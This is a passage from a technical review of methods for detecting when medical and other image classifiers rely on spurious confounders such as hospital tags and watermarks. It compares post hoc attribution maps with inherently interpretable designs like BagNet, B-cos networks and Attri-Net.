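Sun and colleagues applied their scores to CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, with cardiomegaly as the diagnosis. They added three confounders modelled on real artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the light path can cause, and a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The confounder appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with cardiomegaly and on none of the others. They contaminated the test images at the same rate as the training images to imitate a developer whose test data share the bias.

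They trained a ResNet-50 and Attri-Net, which makes its predictions from its own attribution maps, and applied five post hoc explanation methods to the ResNet-50. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients, which measure how the classifier's score responds to small changes in the pixels or in the network's internal features. LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and estimate each part's contribution from the changes in the score. Gifsplanation generates altered versions of the image that change the prediction and marks where they differ.

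Both classifiers came to rely on the confounders. Sun and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. The AUC rose with the contamination rate and was close to 1 at 100%.

Attri-Net gave the most balanced results across the three confounders, and SHAP was the best post hoc method. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines. The version tested assigns credit to whole patches of the image, and a patch can easily cover a small tag but not a set of thin lines. In the example images with lines, only Attri-Net marked the confounder in a way people could recognise. Guided Backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the classifier relied on the confounder, so its score was a poor indicator of reliance.

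Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer SHAP for checking an existing black-box model, and that Attri-Net's result supports the case for inherently interpretable models. They tested only one such model, on one diagnosis. They had planned to include a second, CoDA-Nets, but dropped it because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment. Attri-Net and SHAP explained different classifiers, each on the images where its own classifier's prediction flipped. In the examples, SHAP tended to mark only the confounder, while Attri-Net also marked signs of cardiomegaly. This difference may simply reflect what the two classifiers used.

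Some values at 100% contamination are missing because no prediction flipped, even though the AUC suggests that reliance on the confounder was strongest there. This may be because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a prediction flips only if its score crosses the cut-off between the classes. An assessor can avoid such gaps by also scoring images on which the confounder shifts the log odds by more than a fixed amount.

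### Conspicuous watermarks

Because the clean models in this study had never seen a tag, the study can't fully determine whether a map marks a tag because the model learned that tags indicate disease or because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to separate these two reasons. They wanted to re-examine a well-known 2019 demonstration in which an attribution method marked a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses and the researchers concluded that the model relied on the watermark.

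They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and prepared three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark at a fixed position near the top. In the balanced set, 50% of each class had it. The last set had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network under all three conditions:

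| Training set | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The performance of the networks trained on confounded data fell by 0.133 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they used it. The balanced networks performed almost equally well in all three tests. A good explanation method should therefore give the watermark much more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

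Clark and colleagues measured the relative importance of the watermark (RIW), which is the average attribution of a watermark pixel divided by the average across the whole image. An RIW of 1 means that watermark pixels receive the same attribution as the average pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark receives about 24% of the total attribution.

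They tested five methods that work backwards through the network from its output. Besides Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, these were two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn. LRP-αβ with the same settings had produced the 2019 result. The following averages are for cats with a watermark, the images on which the watermark pushes a confounded network towards the wrong answer:

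| Training set | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermark | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

Every method highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, and most strongly in the networks that had never seen one. An edge detector reached an RIW of 1.79 on the same images. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 42 to 72% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method and the training sets compared, while whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced data explained only 2 to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, determines these maps far more than what the network learned does.

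The colour encoding had a similar effect. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with dark pixels stored as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, which changes neither the picture nor the task. The new networks classified about as well as the earlier ones. With this encoding, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even in the confounded networks, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

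The maps did not show the effect of a missing watermark either. For the confounded networks, a missing watermark is as clear a sign of a cat as a watermark is of a dog, yet the average RIW on images without it was only 1.00 to 1.17.

Despite these results, the maps do contain some information about reliance on the watermark. The figure of 2 to 3% comes from an analysis that pooled images with and without watermarks, and the training set could hardly affect the watermark's share on an image that has none. For LRP-αβ, the gap between confounded and balanced networks on watermarked cats is 0.34. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 across images, so the gap is about one standard deviation. An assessor could detect a difference of that size over hundreds of images, but not from a single map.

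Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution. If half of the watermark's pixels push the score towards "dog" and the other half push it equally far towards "cat", their net effect is zero, but the RIW can still be high. Summing the signed attributions might have separated the networks better. The high values in networks trained without watermarks may also partly reflect a real effect, since the unfamiliar watermark lowered their AUROC from 0.898 to 0.871 on the balanced test images.

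In another experiment, Clark and colleagues made the brightness of the whole image the confounder. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, then measured the share of attribution that fell on the lightness values. The confounded networks' AUROC dropped from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced data. For four of the five methods, this share changed with the brightness of the test image, however the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to both darkening and brightening only in the confounded networks. It had barely separated the confounded from the balanced networks in the watermark experiment, so a method's result with one kind of confounder doesn't reliably predict its result with another.

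All five methods use backward passes through a small network, and Clark and colleagues did not test any inherently interpretable models. Gradient SHAP is a different algorithm from the patch-hiding SHAP that did well on chest X-rays. The two studies agree on their most similar methods, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, which both failed to show whether a model relied on the confounder.

### The control model

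An explanation may mark a confounder because the model learned to associate it with a class, because it is conspicuous, or because nothing like it appeared in the training data. A disclosure score combines the learned association with conspicuousness if the model relies on the confounder, and conspicuousness with novelty if the model was trained without it. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore does not isolate the learned association, because the difference also depends on novelty. With Integrated Gradients on the watermarked cats, the score is 1.89 for the model that relies on the watermark and 2.44 for the model trained without it. The difference of −0.55 could be misread as evidence that reliance makes the method mark the watermark less.

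Training the control model on images where the confounder is common, and equally frequent in every class, removes the effect of novelty. Comparing against this model gives 1.89 − 1.72 = 0.17, which is small but has the right sign. Every disclosure score therefore needs a control model trained with the confounder present but uninformative about the class.

The control should match the copy that relies on the confounder in everything except how the confounder relates to the class, so the confounder should be equally common in both training sets. If half the patients are ill, and tags appear on 80% of ill patients' films and none of the healthy patients' films, the control's training data should have tags on 40% of the films in each class. The assessor then uses paired images to check that adding the tag barely changes the control's scores. A control may still use an uninformative watermark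 to correct for the pixels it covers, much as a model can use film exposure to correct the appearance of a lesion. An explanation that marks the watermark would then be faithful, even though the watermark is not a shortcut.

Few or none of the control's predictions will flip, so Sun and colleagues' restriction would leave little or nothing to score. The assessor should instead score both models on the images where the reliant copy's prediction flips. Suppose the reliant copy's confounder sensitivity on these images is 0.75. If the control scores 0.70, the method marks tags almost regardless of whether the model relies on them, and only 0.05 of the score reflects what the model learned. If the control scores 0.12, the difference is 0.63 and the method distinguishes the two models well.

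Inherently interpretable models need a control too, since the network that generates Attri-Net's maps could also respond to conspicuous objects. Sun and colleagues had no such control, so it is still unclear how much of Attri-Net's confounder sensitivity comes from learned reliance on the confounder.

Adebayo and colleagues had already compared models that rely on a tag with "normal" models that do not, although they selected the normal models for their low spurious score instead of training them on uninformative tags. They used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, to compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On hand radiographs, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81 for the reliant models and 0.61 for the normal ones, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46. Guided Backpropagation scored higher on both, but the two methods separated reliant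 from normal models about equally well, with differences of 0.20 and 0.21. In a dog-breed task, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal more for normal models (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71).

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which compares the model under test with a control trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across classes, and with another model trained to predict that attribute. For each model, OSCAR ranks image regions by their typical attribution over the whole test set. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the control's ranking is, this suggests a shortcut. The paper applies OSCAR to chest X-rays, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the diagnosis and the patient's sex as the attribute, a confounder that nobody can outline on the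 image in advance. The method still requires a label for the attribute on every training image, and a resemblance between rankings is only correlational evidence that the model relies on the attribute.

### Attention maps in digital pathology

Microscope slides of tissue are too large for an ordinary classifier, so developers cut each slide into small tiles. A common design, attention-based multiple instance learning, gives each tile a weight and combines the weighted tiles to predict a label for the slide. The weights are part of the computation, and pathologists can view them as a map. *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues, 2024) adapted Sun and colleagues' test to such maps.

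They used CAMELYON16, which has 399 slides of lymph node tissue, some with breast cancer metastases. To the slides with metastases they added the words "Clever Hans", a blur or a red pen mark. In some experiments they altered all of these slides and varied the share of tiles altered in each. In others they varied the share of these slides they altered, and altered half of the tiles in each.

Confounder sensitivity would work poorly here because half of a slide's tiles can't fit into a small top-ranked group. Albuquerque and colleagues instead take the 20% of tiles with the highest weights and compare precision, the share of these tiles that are altered, with prevalence, the share of all the slide's tiles that are altered. Their score, confounder robustness, is the share of slides on which precision exceeds prevalence, counting only slides whose prediction the alteration flips. Despite its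 name, the score measures whether the explanation reveals the confounder, not whether the classifier resists it.

Classification performance mostly rose with the amount of alteration, more so when every metastatic slide was altered. Confounder robustness also rose and the NCC fell, so the maps increasingly marked the altered tiles. When few slides were altered, confounder robustness rose much more for the inserted text than for blur or pen marks. Albuquerque and colleagues suspect that the NCC was low for blur because blurred tiles are hard to extract information from and make the weights unstable. If so, the maps would change even for a classifier that had learned nothing from blur. The study had no control trained with blurred tiles in both classes, which could have tested this.

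Confounder robustness also doesn't measure how far precision exceeds prevalence. If 500 of a slide's 1,000 tiles are altered, a map succeeds whether 101 or all 200 of its top 200 tiles are altered. Random weights would succeed on nearly half of such slides. If every tile is altered, no map can succeed, because precision and prevalence both equal 1.

### What each score measures

A simple map shows how the scores treat confounders of different sizes. Suppose it gives 1,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels the value 1 and the rest 0, and that precision refers to these 1,000 pixels:

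| Confounder and map | Confounder sensitivity | Precision (prevalence) | RIW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-pixel tag, 150 of its pixels marked | 0.75 | 0.15 (0.02) | 7.5 |
| 200-pixel tag, pixels marked at random | 0.10 | 0.02 (0.02) | 1 |
| 2,000-pixel band, all marked pixels inside it | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.20) | 5 |

The map of the tag has higher confounder sensitivity, even though the map of the band marks nothing outside the confounder and so has higher precision. For maps of this kind, RIW is ten times the confounder sensitivity, so large confounders limit its maximum in the same way. On real maps, RIW also depends on the size of the attributions, and a few extreme pixels can raise it. Confounder sensitivity depends only on their ranks, so a tag can score 1 while receiving a small part of the total attribution.

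Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with an ideal map penalises attribution outside the tag. Even if a model uses both the tag and the heart, the comparison would score a map that marks only the tag above one that marks both. Confounder sensitivity can give both maps the top score, so it is the better measure for models that combine core features with confounders.

The similarity measure also barely separates a perfect explanation from noise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* applied it to artificial heatmaps for pictures of simple shapes, where the confounder was a stripe. A perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. The paper proposes training a second classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a model that relies on the confounder or from one that doesn't. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations of unseen models, and 0.5 means that it found no usable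 information. Noise scored 0.512, and real heatmaps of models that relied on a small square scored 0.799.

This score has a meaningful zero point, but it measures whether the information exists anywhere in the explanation, including in patterns that people can't see. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reader could find the confounder. The clean models were also trained on images without the confounder, so the second classifier could succeed by detecting their reaction to an unfamiliar feature. Replacing them with models trained on images where the confounder appears but doesn't predict the class would rule this out. That would take a lot of compute, since the paper trained 100 models of each kind for every confounder.

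### Maps as warnings of individual errors

Even when maps score high on disclosure for images that a classifier gets wrong because of a known tag, a doctor may still be unable to recognise errors from the maps alone. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps help to detect errors whose cause nobody has identified. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. This ratio has the same form as RIW, but applies to the area where the evidence should be.

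If the maps highlighted areas outside the chest more when the network was wrong, this measure would separate false findings from true ones. For one network, a DenseNet-121, the probability that a true finding had a higher value than a false one was 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi, where 0.5 is chance. The distance of the network's score from its cut-off did better at both, at 0.646 and 0.685. Combining the map measure with the network's confidence, in a formula fitted at the training hospital, never improved detection by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made detection worse for this network, because the relation between the maps and correctness had reversed.

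Chapagai and colleagues planted no confounder, and many of the errors probably had other causes. Their measure would also miss a confounder inside the chest, such as a drain for treating a collapsed lung.

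## Models that add up evidence from image regions

Sun and colleagues claim that an inherently interpretable model by definition reveals its reliance on a spurious signal. The claim rests on the argument that a hospital tag can raise the score only through some quantity in the model's computation, and that the explanation displays those quantities. This works for the additive models in the four-image example, where the tag has its own term. But in an image classifier, a neural network computes the terms, and a term that belongs to one part of the image may depend on pixels in another part.

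### Completeness and locality

Suppose a model's score for a class is a sum of contributions from n regions of the image x:

s(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)

The explanation is a map of these contributions. The map is complete if the contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant. It is local if each region's contribution depends only on the pixels in that region. If a map is both complete and local, adding a tag to one region changes only that region's contribution, and the score changes by the same amount.

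A map that is complete but not local can fail to show the tag's effect on the score. Let L be 1 if there is a lesion and T be 1 if there is a tag, and suppose the score is L × (1 + 2T). A model could compute this as a contribution of 1 + 2T from the lesion and 0 from the tag. On an image with both, the map assigns 3 to the lesion and 0 to the tag. These contributions add up exactly to the score, but removing the tag would lower the score from 3 to 1.

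Even a complete and local map may not highlight a tag that affects the score. Suppose an empty corner contributes −0.5 to the score for "ill", and the same corner with a tag contributes 0. The tag raises the score by 0.5, but the corner looks blank on the tagged image's map. The effect is visible only as a negative value on the untagged image's map, or as a difference between the two maps. Completeness and locality do guarantee that comparing the two maps will locate the tag's effect.

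### Classifying patches separately

The simplest way to make a map local is to classify each part of the image without access to the others. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) does this with a model called BagNet. BagNet applies the same network to every small square patch of a photograph to produce a value for each class, then averages these values over all patches. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The patches overlap, so a pixel can affect the map up to 16 pixels away, but no further.

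Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches with the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who photograph a tench usually hold it up. These patches revealed a confounder that nobody had deliberately added to the data. BagNet's design did not prevent it from using the fingers, which are the kind of small, distinctive feature that a patch classifier can recognise. The patches don't show how many tench photographs BagNet would misclassify without the fingers.

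The same search may also give clues about standard networks. Brendel and Bethge found that masking the regions BagNet's maps ranked highest lowered the scores of several standard networks more than masking the regions chosen by common attribution methods. Because the maps come from a different model, they can suggest where to look for a confounder in a standard network but can't show that the network relies on it.

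Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, applied the idea to chest X-rays. Their model divides an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 patches that don't overlap. For each disease, an EfficientNetV2-S network gives patch i a value zᵢ, and the model computes the probability p from the average:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) ÷ 64, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Z))

Averaging does not protect the model from a confounder in a single patch, because the patch values have no upper limit. If a tag raises its patch's value by 192, Z rises by 3, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 20. The model still has full access to tags and letters, but it classifies each patch without using the patch's position, so it can't easily learn that shoulders in the top corners indicate COVID-19, as the networks of DeGrave and colleagues apparently did.

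MedicalPatchNet performed about as well as an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S on the CheXpert test images. Its average AUROC was 0.907, against 0.908 for EfficientNetV2-S, over the ten findings for which radiologists had outlined the abnormal areas, and 0.902 against 0.911 over all fourteen labels. The exception was pneumonia, on which MedicalPatchNet did worse. Classifying patches independently reduced accuracy only slightly on X-rays from the same collection as the training data, but this comparison does not test robustness.

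Wienholt and colleagues then compared the maps with the radiologists' outlines. The hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the most strongly marked pixel falls inside the outline, was 0.485 for MedicalPatchNet's map of patch values, 0.376 for Grad-CAM applied to the ordinary network, and 0.814 for a radiologist. Results were mixed for the overlap between the marked and outlined areas. When false positives and missed findings were included, MedicalPatchNet's best version scored 0.069 and Grad-CAM scored 0.052. On correctly detected findings alone, MedicalPatchNet scored 0.168, lower than Grad-CAM at 0.227 and its variant Grad-CAM++ at 0.238.

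Localisation is a poor measure of how well a method reveals what a model relies on, as Wienholt and colleagues point out. They describe a hypothetical network that detects fractures solely from the letter "R" on the film. A method that correctly marks the letter would never hit the fracture, so it would get a lower hit rate than a worse explanation that marks random bones and sometimes hits the fracture by chance. In one of their examples, a film led to a false diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the maps of both models pointed to a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. MedicalPatchNet traced the tube's course most clearly. This is direct evidence that the design can reveal a natural confounder, but it comes from a single film, and Grad-CAM also succeeded on it.

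The map can still mislead a reader who looks only at its strongest regions. Suppose ten lung patches each have a value of 5, the patch with a tag has 4, and the other 53 have 0. The average is 54/64, or 0.84. If the tag's patch would be 0 without the tag, removing the tag lowers the average to 50/64, or 0.78, which would change the diagnosis if the cut-off were 0.80. Yet the top 10% of pixels lie entirely in the lungs, so the confounder sensitivity is 0. A list of all patch values would reveal the tag better than a list of only the top patches.

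Post-processing can also weaken the guarantee. To make the map less blocky, MedicalPatchNet can shift the image several times, classify each shifted copy and average the maps. Only the map from the unshifted image shows the computation behind the prediction. Another version multiplies all patch values by the predicted probability. If a tag causes the model to miss a disease, giving it a probability of 0.05, the patch values shrink to a twentieth of their original size, and the evidence of the error nearly disappears on a fixed colour scale.

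A patch model cannot use relations between distant parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge note that BagNet would find more evidence for a bicycle in five separate wheels than in a normal photograph of a bicycle. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of lung congestion, which often appears as an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs. MedicalPatchNet can add up the evidence for each sign, but it can't count the combination as stronger evidence than that total. It also can't compare the heart's width with the chest's, a standard test for cardiomegaly, so it must rely on local signs that accompany the condition. These include the heart's edge, but could also include a pacemaker.

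Two kinds of confounder that the model relies on are hard to see on the map. A difference in contrast between scanners changes all patches similarly, so the map looks roughly uniform. When a drain and a lesion lie in the same patch, the map gives them a single value, because the network that classifies the patch is still a black box. Smaller patches would separate more objects but leave the model less of the context it needs.

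### B-cos networks

B-cos networks let information from all parts of the image interact and still produce a complete map. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. This sum equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w), where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x and cos(x, w) measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

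B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1. A larger B reduces the output for inputs that don't match the weights. If the cosine is 0.5, for example, the output is half its maximum with B = 1 and a quarter with B = 2.

A B-cos layer can also be written as a matrix multiplied by its input. The rows of the matrix are the units' weights, each multiplied by |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹. For a given image these factors are just numbers, so every layer acts as an ordinary matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all layers gives a single matrix W(x). The network's output is then exactly

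f(x) = W(x)x

To preserve this property, Böhle and colleagues remove the usual non-linear functions and normalisation layers from the network. They let each unit pass on the larger of two B-cos outputs, because for any given image this only selects one of two linear calculations. The row of W(x) for a class contains one weight for each input value. Multiplying each weight by its input value, and adding the products over a pixel's colour channels, gives that pixel's contribution. The contributions sum to the class score before the network adds a constant.

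The map is complete, but it isn't local, because the cosines that determine W(x) depend on the whole image. A single unit with B = 2 is enough to show the consequences. Let its two inputs be a lesion with value 1 and a tag with value 0 or 1:

| Weights (lesion, tag) | Score without tag | Score with tag | Contributions with tag (lesion, tag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71, 0.71 |
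| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71, 0 |

In the top row, the tag raises the score by 0.91, but its contribution is only 0.71. The rest of the increase comes from the lesion's contribution, which rises from 0.50 to 0.71 because the tag makes the input match the weights better. In the bottom row, the tag has no weight, so its contribution is 0, but it still lowers the score by 0.29 because it turns the input away from the direction of the weights. Someone who reads each contribution as the effect of removing that feature would underestimate the tag's effect in the top row and miss it in the bottom row.

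These are small examples, and such effects may be weak in a trained network. Böhle and colleagues also feed the network each colour value v together with 1 − v, so the vectors for black and white pixels have the same length. Changing a pixel from mid-grey to white still lengthens its vector by a factor of about 1.4. We can't tell from the formula alone how much of a tag's influence appears at the tag.

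The design doesn't make the network more robust either. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, and a unit can approach its maximum output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. The weights therefore come to resemble patterns that recur in the images of a class, such as a hospital tag on most of the ill patients' films. In a simple problem with one unit, Böhle and colleagues found that for large B, the best weights matched the cluster of points for one class regardless of where the other class lay. If this carried over to images, even a tag equally common in both classes could become part of the pattern.

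A larger B may increase reliance on a confounder. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the method to language models, gives an example in which the models labelled a harmless text as toxic and became more confident in that label as B increased. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations between single words and the label. Larger values of B also produced explanations with fewer highlighted words, so the setting that makes an explanation easier to read could make the predictions less robust. The evidence is one example from text, so a designer of image classifiers should test several values of B on data with a planted confounder before choosing one.

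Böhle and colleagues evaluated their B-cos image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, neither of which contains a planted confounder. The argument that these networks reveal confounders therefore rests mainly on the completeness of their maps.

### Similarity to support images

B-cos networks have no global explanation, because W(x) is different for every image. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, add one by comparing each new image with a few training images. A B-cos network turns the image into a list of 128 numbers, f, and the model sets any negative numbers to zero. It stores similar lists v₁, v₂ and v₃ for three "support images" of each class. The score for class c is

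μ_c = b + [sim(f, v₁) + sim(f, v₂) + sim(f, v₃)] ÷ τ

Here sim is the output of a B-cos unit whose weights are the support image's list, b is a fixed constant, and the temperature τ keeps the scores in a suitable range. If the similarities are 60, 45 and 15 and τ is 30, the support images add 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score. After each round of training, an algorithm sorts each class's images into three clusters by their lists of numbers, and the image nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a support image.

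The user sees how much each support image added to the score, along with maps of the regions that mattered in the new image and in each support image. The support images and their maps are the same for every prediction, so a developer can check them before the model is used. When Wolf and colleagues trained SIC on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the map for one support image of the "TV/monitor" class marked the keyboard as well as the monitor. They concluded that the model had picked up this bias from the data. They did not test how the score would change without the keyboard.

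A confounder can easily be missing from all three images. If 20% of a class's training images carried a tag and the model chose three at random, about half the time none of the three would have the tag (0.8³ = 0.51). Clustering may improve the odds of including a tagged image if the network gives tagged images distinctly different lists of numbers. In the chest X-ray experiment, the maps for some support images covered most of the film, and Wolf and colleagues found them hard to interpret. A map like this includes any tag in the image without singling it out.

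Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies six axioms from earlier work on attribution methods. They present a proof that SIC and other B-cos networks satisfy all six:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the model's output.
- Sensitivity: if changing one feature changes the output, that feature has a non-zero contribution.
- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output for every input have the same contributions.
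- Dummy: a feature that the model doesn't depend on has a contribution of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that can be swapped without changing the output have the same contribution.

Sensitivity is the axiom closest to the disclosure requirement, because if it held, any tag whose removal changed the score would have a non-zero value on the map. The proof treats W(x) as fixed while explaining an image. That is enough for completeness, which concerns a single image, but sensitivity compares two images, and W(x) can differ between them. The bottom row of the B-cos example is a counterexample to sensitivity, since changing only the tag lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.71 although the tag's contribution is 0 both times.

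The proof of implementation invariance has a similar gap. It relies on the inference that two models with equal outputs must have equal matrices, which is valid for fixed matrices but not for ones that vary with the image. If the score is L × T, where L represents the lesion and T the tag, one model could use T as the weight of L and another could use L as the weight of T. Both models would give the same score on every image, but the first would attribute it to the lesion and the second to the tag. The axioms are therefore much weaker evidence of disclosure than the word "proof" suggests.

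FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed or replaced to test explanations. On its measure of background independence, SIC scored 0.99, compared with 0.87 for a plain B-cos network and 1.00 for BagNet. SIC's maps and predictions thus seem to depend little on irrelevant scenery. This doesn't show how SIC would behave if the scenery predicted the species in training.

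Restricting a classifier to small patches, as BagNet does, can reduce its accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 87.2% of the images correctly, a B-cos version 85.5%, SIC 83.5% and a BagNet with 17-pixel patches 62.3%. The gap was much smaller on chest X-rays, where an ordinary DenseNet-121 scored 79.8%, SIC 79.1% and BagNet 77.7%, averaged over the two classes. When small patches contain enough information for the task, a designer can get a stronger guarantee of disclosure with little loss of accuracy.

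### Counterfactual maps with logistic regression

For each disease c, Attri-Net uses a generator network to produce a map M_c(x) such that x + M_c(x) looks like an X-ray of someone without the disease. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish these altered images from real X-rays without the disease, and the generator is trained to make them hard to distinguish. A penalty keeps the changes small. An X-ray that shows an enlarged heart needs large changes to look healthy, while a healthy one needs almost none, so the size and position of the changes carry information about the diagnosis.

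The classifier then uses only the map. It averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduces a film of 320 by 320 pixels to 100 numbers, and combines them by logistic regression:

p(disease c) = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₀₀m₁₀₀)

Here mⱼ is the average of the map in block j, wⱼ is that block's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The local explanation is the map multiplied by the weights, so it shows the terms of this sum before averaging.

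There are two reasons to expect a hospital tag to appear on the map. If only ill patients' films carry tags, the generator must remove the tag to make a film look healthy. Training also rewards maps that help the classifier, and the tag helps. But the design doesn't guarantee that the tag will appear. Although the map contains all of the classifier's input, the generator receives the whole film, so a change in one part of the map can depend on another part of the film. The generator could respond to a tag by changing the area around the heart, and the map would then show the tag's influence in the wrong place.

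An experiment in *Attri-Net* shows that equally complete maps can differ greatly in readability. On ChestX-ray8, another large collection of X-rays, a version trained only to classify had an AUC of 0.756. Adding the discriminator and the penalty on large changes raised the AUC to 0.778 but changed the maps far more. The researchers combined the maps of one ill patient and three patients without the disease, and measured the share of attribution on the ill patient. This share rose from 0.436 to 0.954, where 0.25 would mean that the maps didn't distinguish the patients at all. Both versions make their predictions from their maps in the same way, so the improvement came from the additional training terms.

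Attri-Net doesn't resist confounders by itself. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, its AUC on contaminated films rose with the contamination rate, just as a ResNet-50's did. Among these designs, it has the best evidence that it reveals confounders, both from that comparison with post hoc methods and from a test of its global explanation. In the test, the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert films with cardiomegaly and examined the class centre, an average of the maps for films with the disease. The text was clearly legible on the class centre, and the confounder sensitivity was 0.747, compared with a chance level of 0.10. A developer could have noticed the tag without choosing a particular film to inspect.

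The class centre shows that the generator tends to remove the tag, but the tag's effect on the prediction also depends on the classifier's weights for the blocks where it lies, which the class centre doesn't include. A tag in a block with a weight near zero would appear on the class centre without affecting the diagnosis through that block. *Attri-Net* presents the class centres together with the weights, so a developer can check for this, but the value of 0.747 refers to the class centre alone. The tag was also faintly visible on the class centres for edema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had added it only to films with cardiomegaly. They attribute this to a correlation between the two diseases.

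The researchers then tried to stop the model from using the tag. They added a term to the training objective that penalises attribution outside a chosen region:

guidance loss = 1 − (absolute attribution inside the region ÷ total absolute attribution)

The region covered the centre of the film and left out the tag. After training with this term, the text disappeared from the class centre, and confounder sensitivity fell to 0.002. *Attri-Net* takes this as a sign that the model depended less on the tag.

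The paper reports no accuracy or AUC for this experiment, with or without the tag, so it is unclear whether the predictions became more robust. The guidance loss directly rewards a map with nothing at the tag's location, so it would produce a low confounder sensitivity even if the tag still influenced the predictions. The classifier could no longer use the blocks around the tag, but the tag could still affect how the generator drew the map near the heart. Without a test on paired films, the fall from 0.747 to 0.002 is evidence about the explanation but only indirect evidence about robustness.

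Results on the original films leave the same question open. For CheXpert, the researchers used a similar loss with regions based on outlines of disease. The share of attribution within the true outlines rose from 0.207 to 0.400, while the AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.848. They suggest that the unguided model may have reached its higher AUC by using irrelevant features. The guidance could also have kept the model from using useful information outside the outlines, and only tests on films without the original confounders could show which explanation is right. Researchers have also guided B-cos networks with annotations.

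### Evidence against a class

Many of these maps show only positive contributions. Attri-Net's local explanation keeps only the positive values of the weighted map. Wolf and colleagues also display only positive evidence when explaining a prediction, arguing that negative contributions can't increase the probability of the class. This is reasonable for explaining why the model predicted a disease, but it is a serious gap when the reader wants to know why the model missed one.

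For example, coloured patches led Nauta and colleagues' classifier to call malignant skin lesions benign. Suppose a complete and local model gives a lesion a contribution of 2 to the "malignant" score and a patch a contribution of −3. The total is −1, so the model misses the cancer. A map of positive contributions would show the lesion but not the patch, so the error would seem to come from weak evidence in the lesion.

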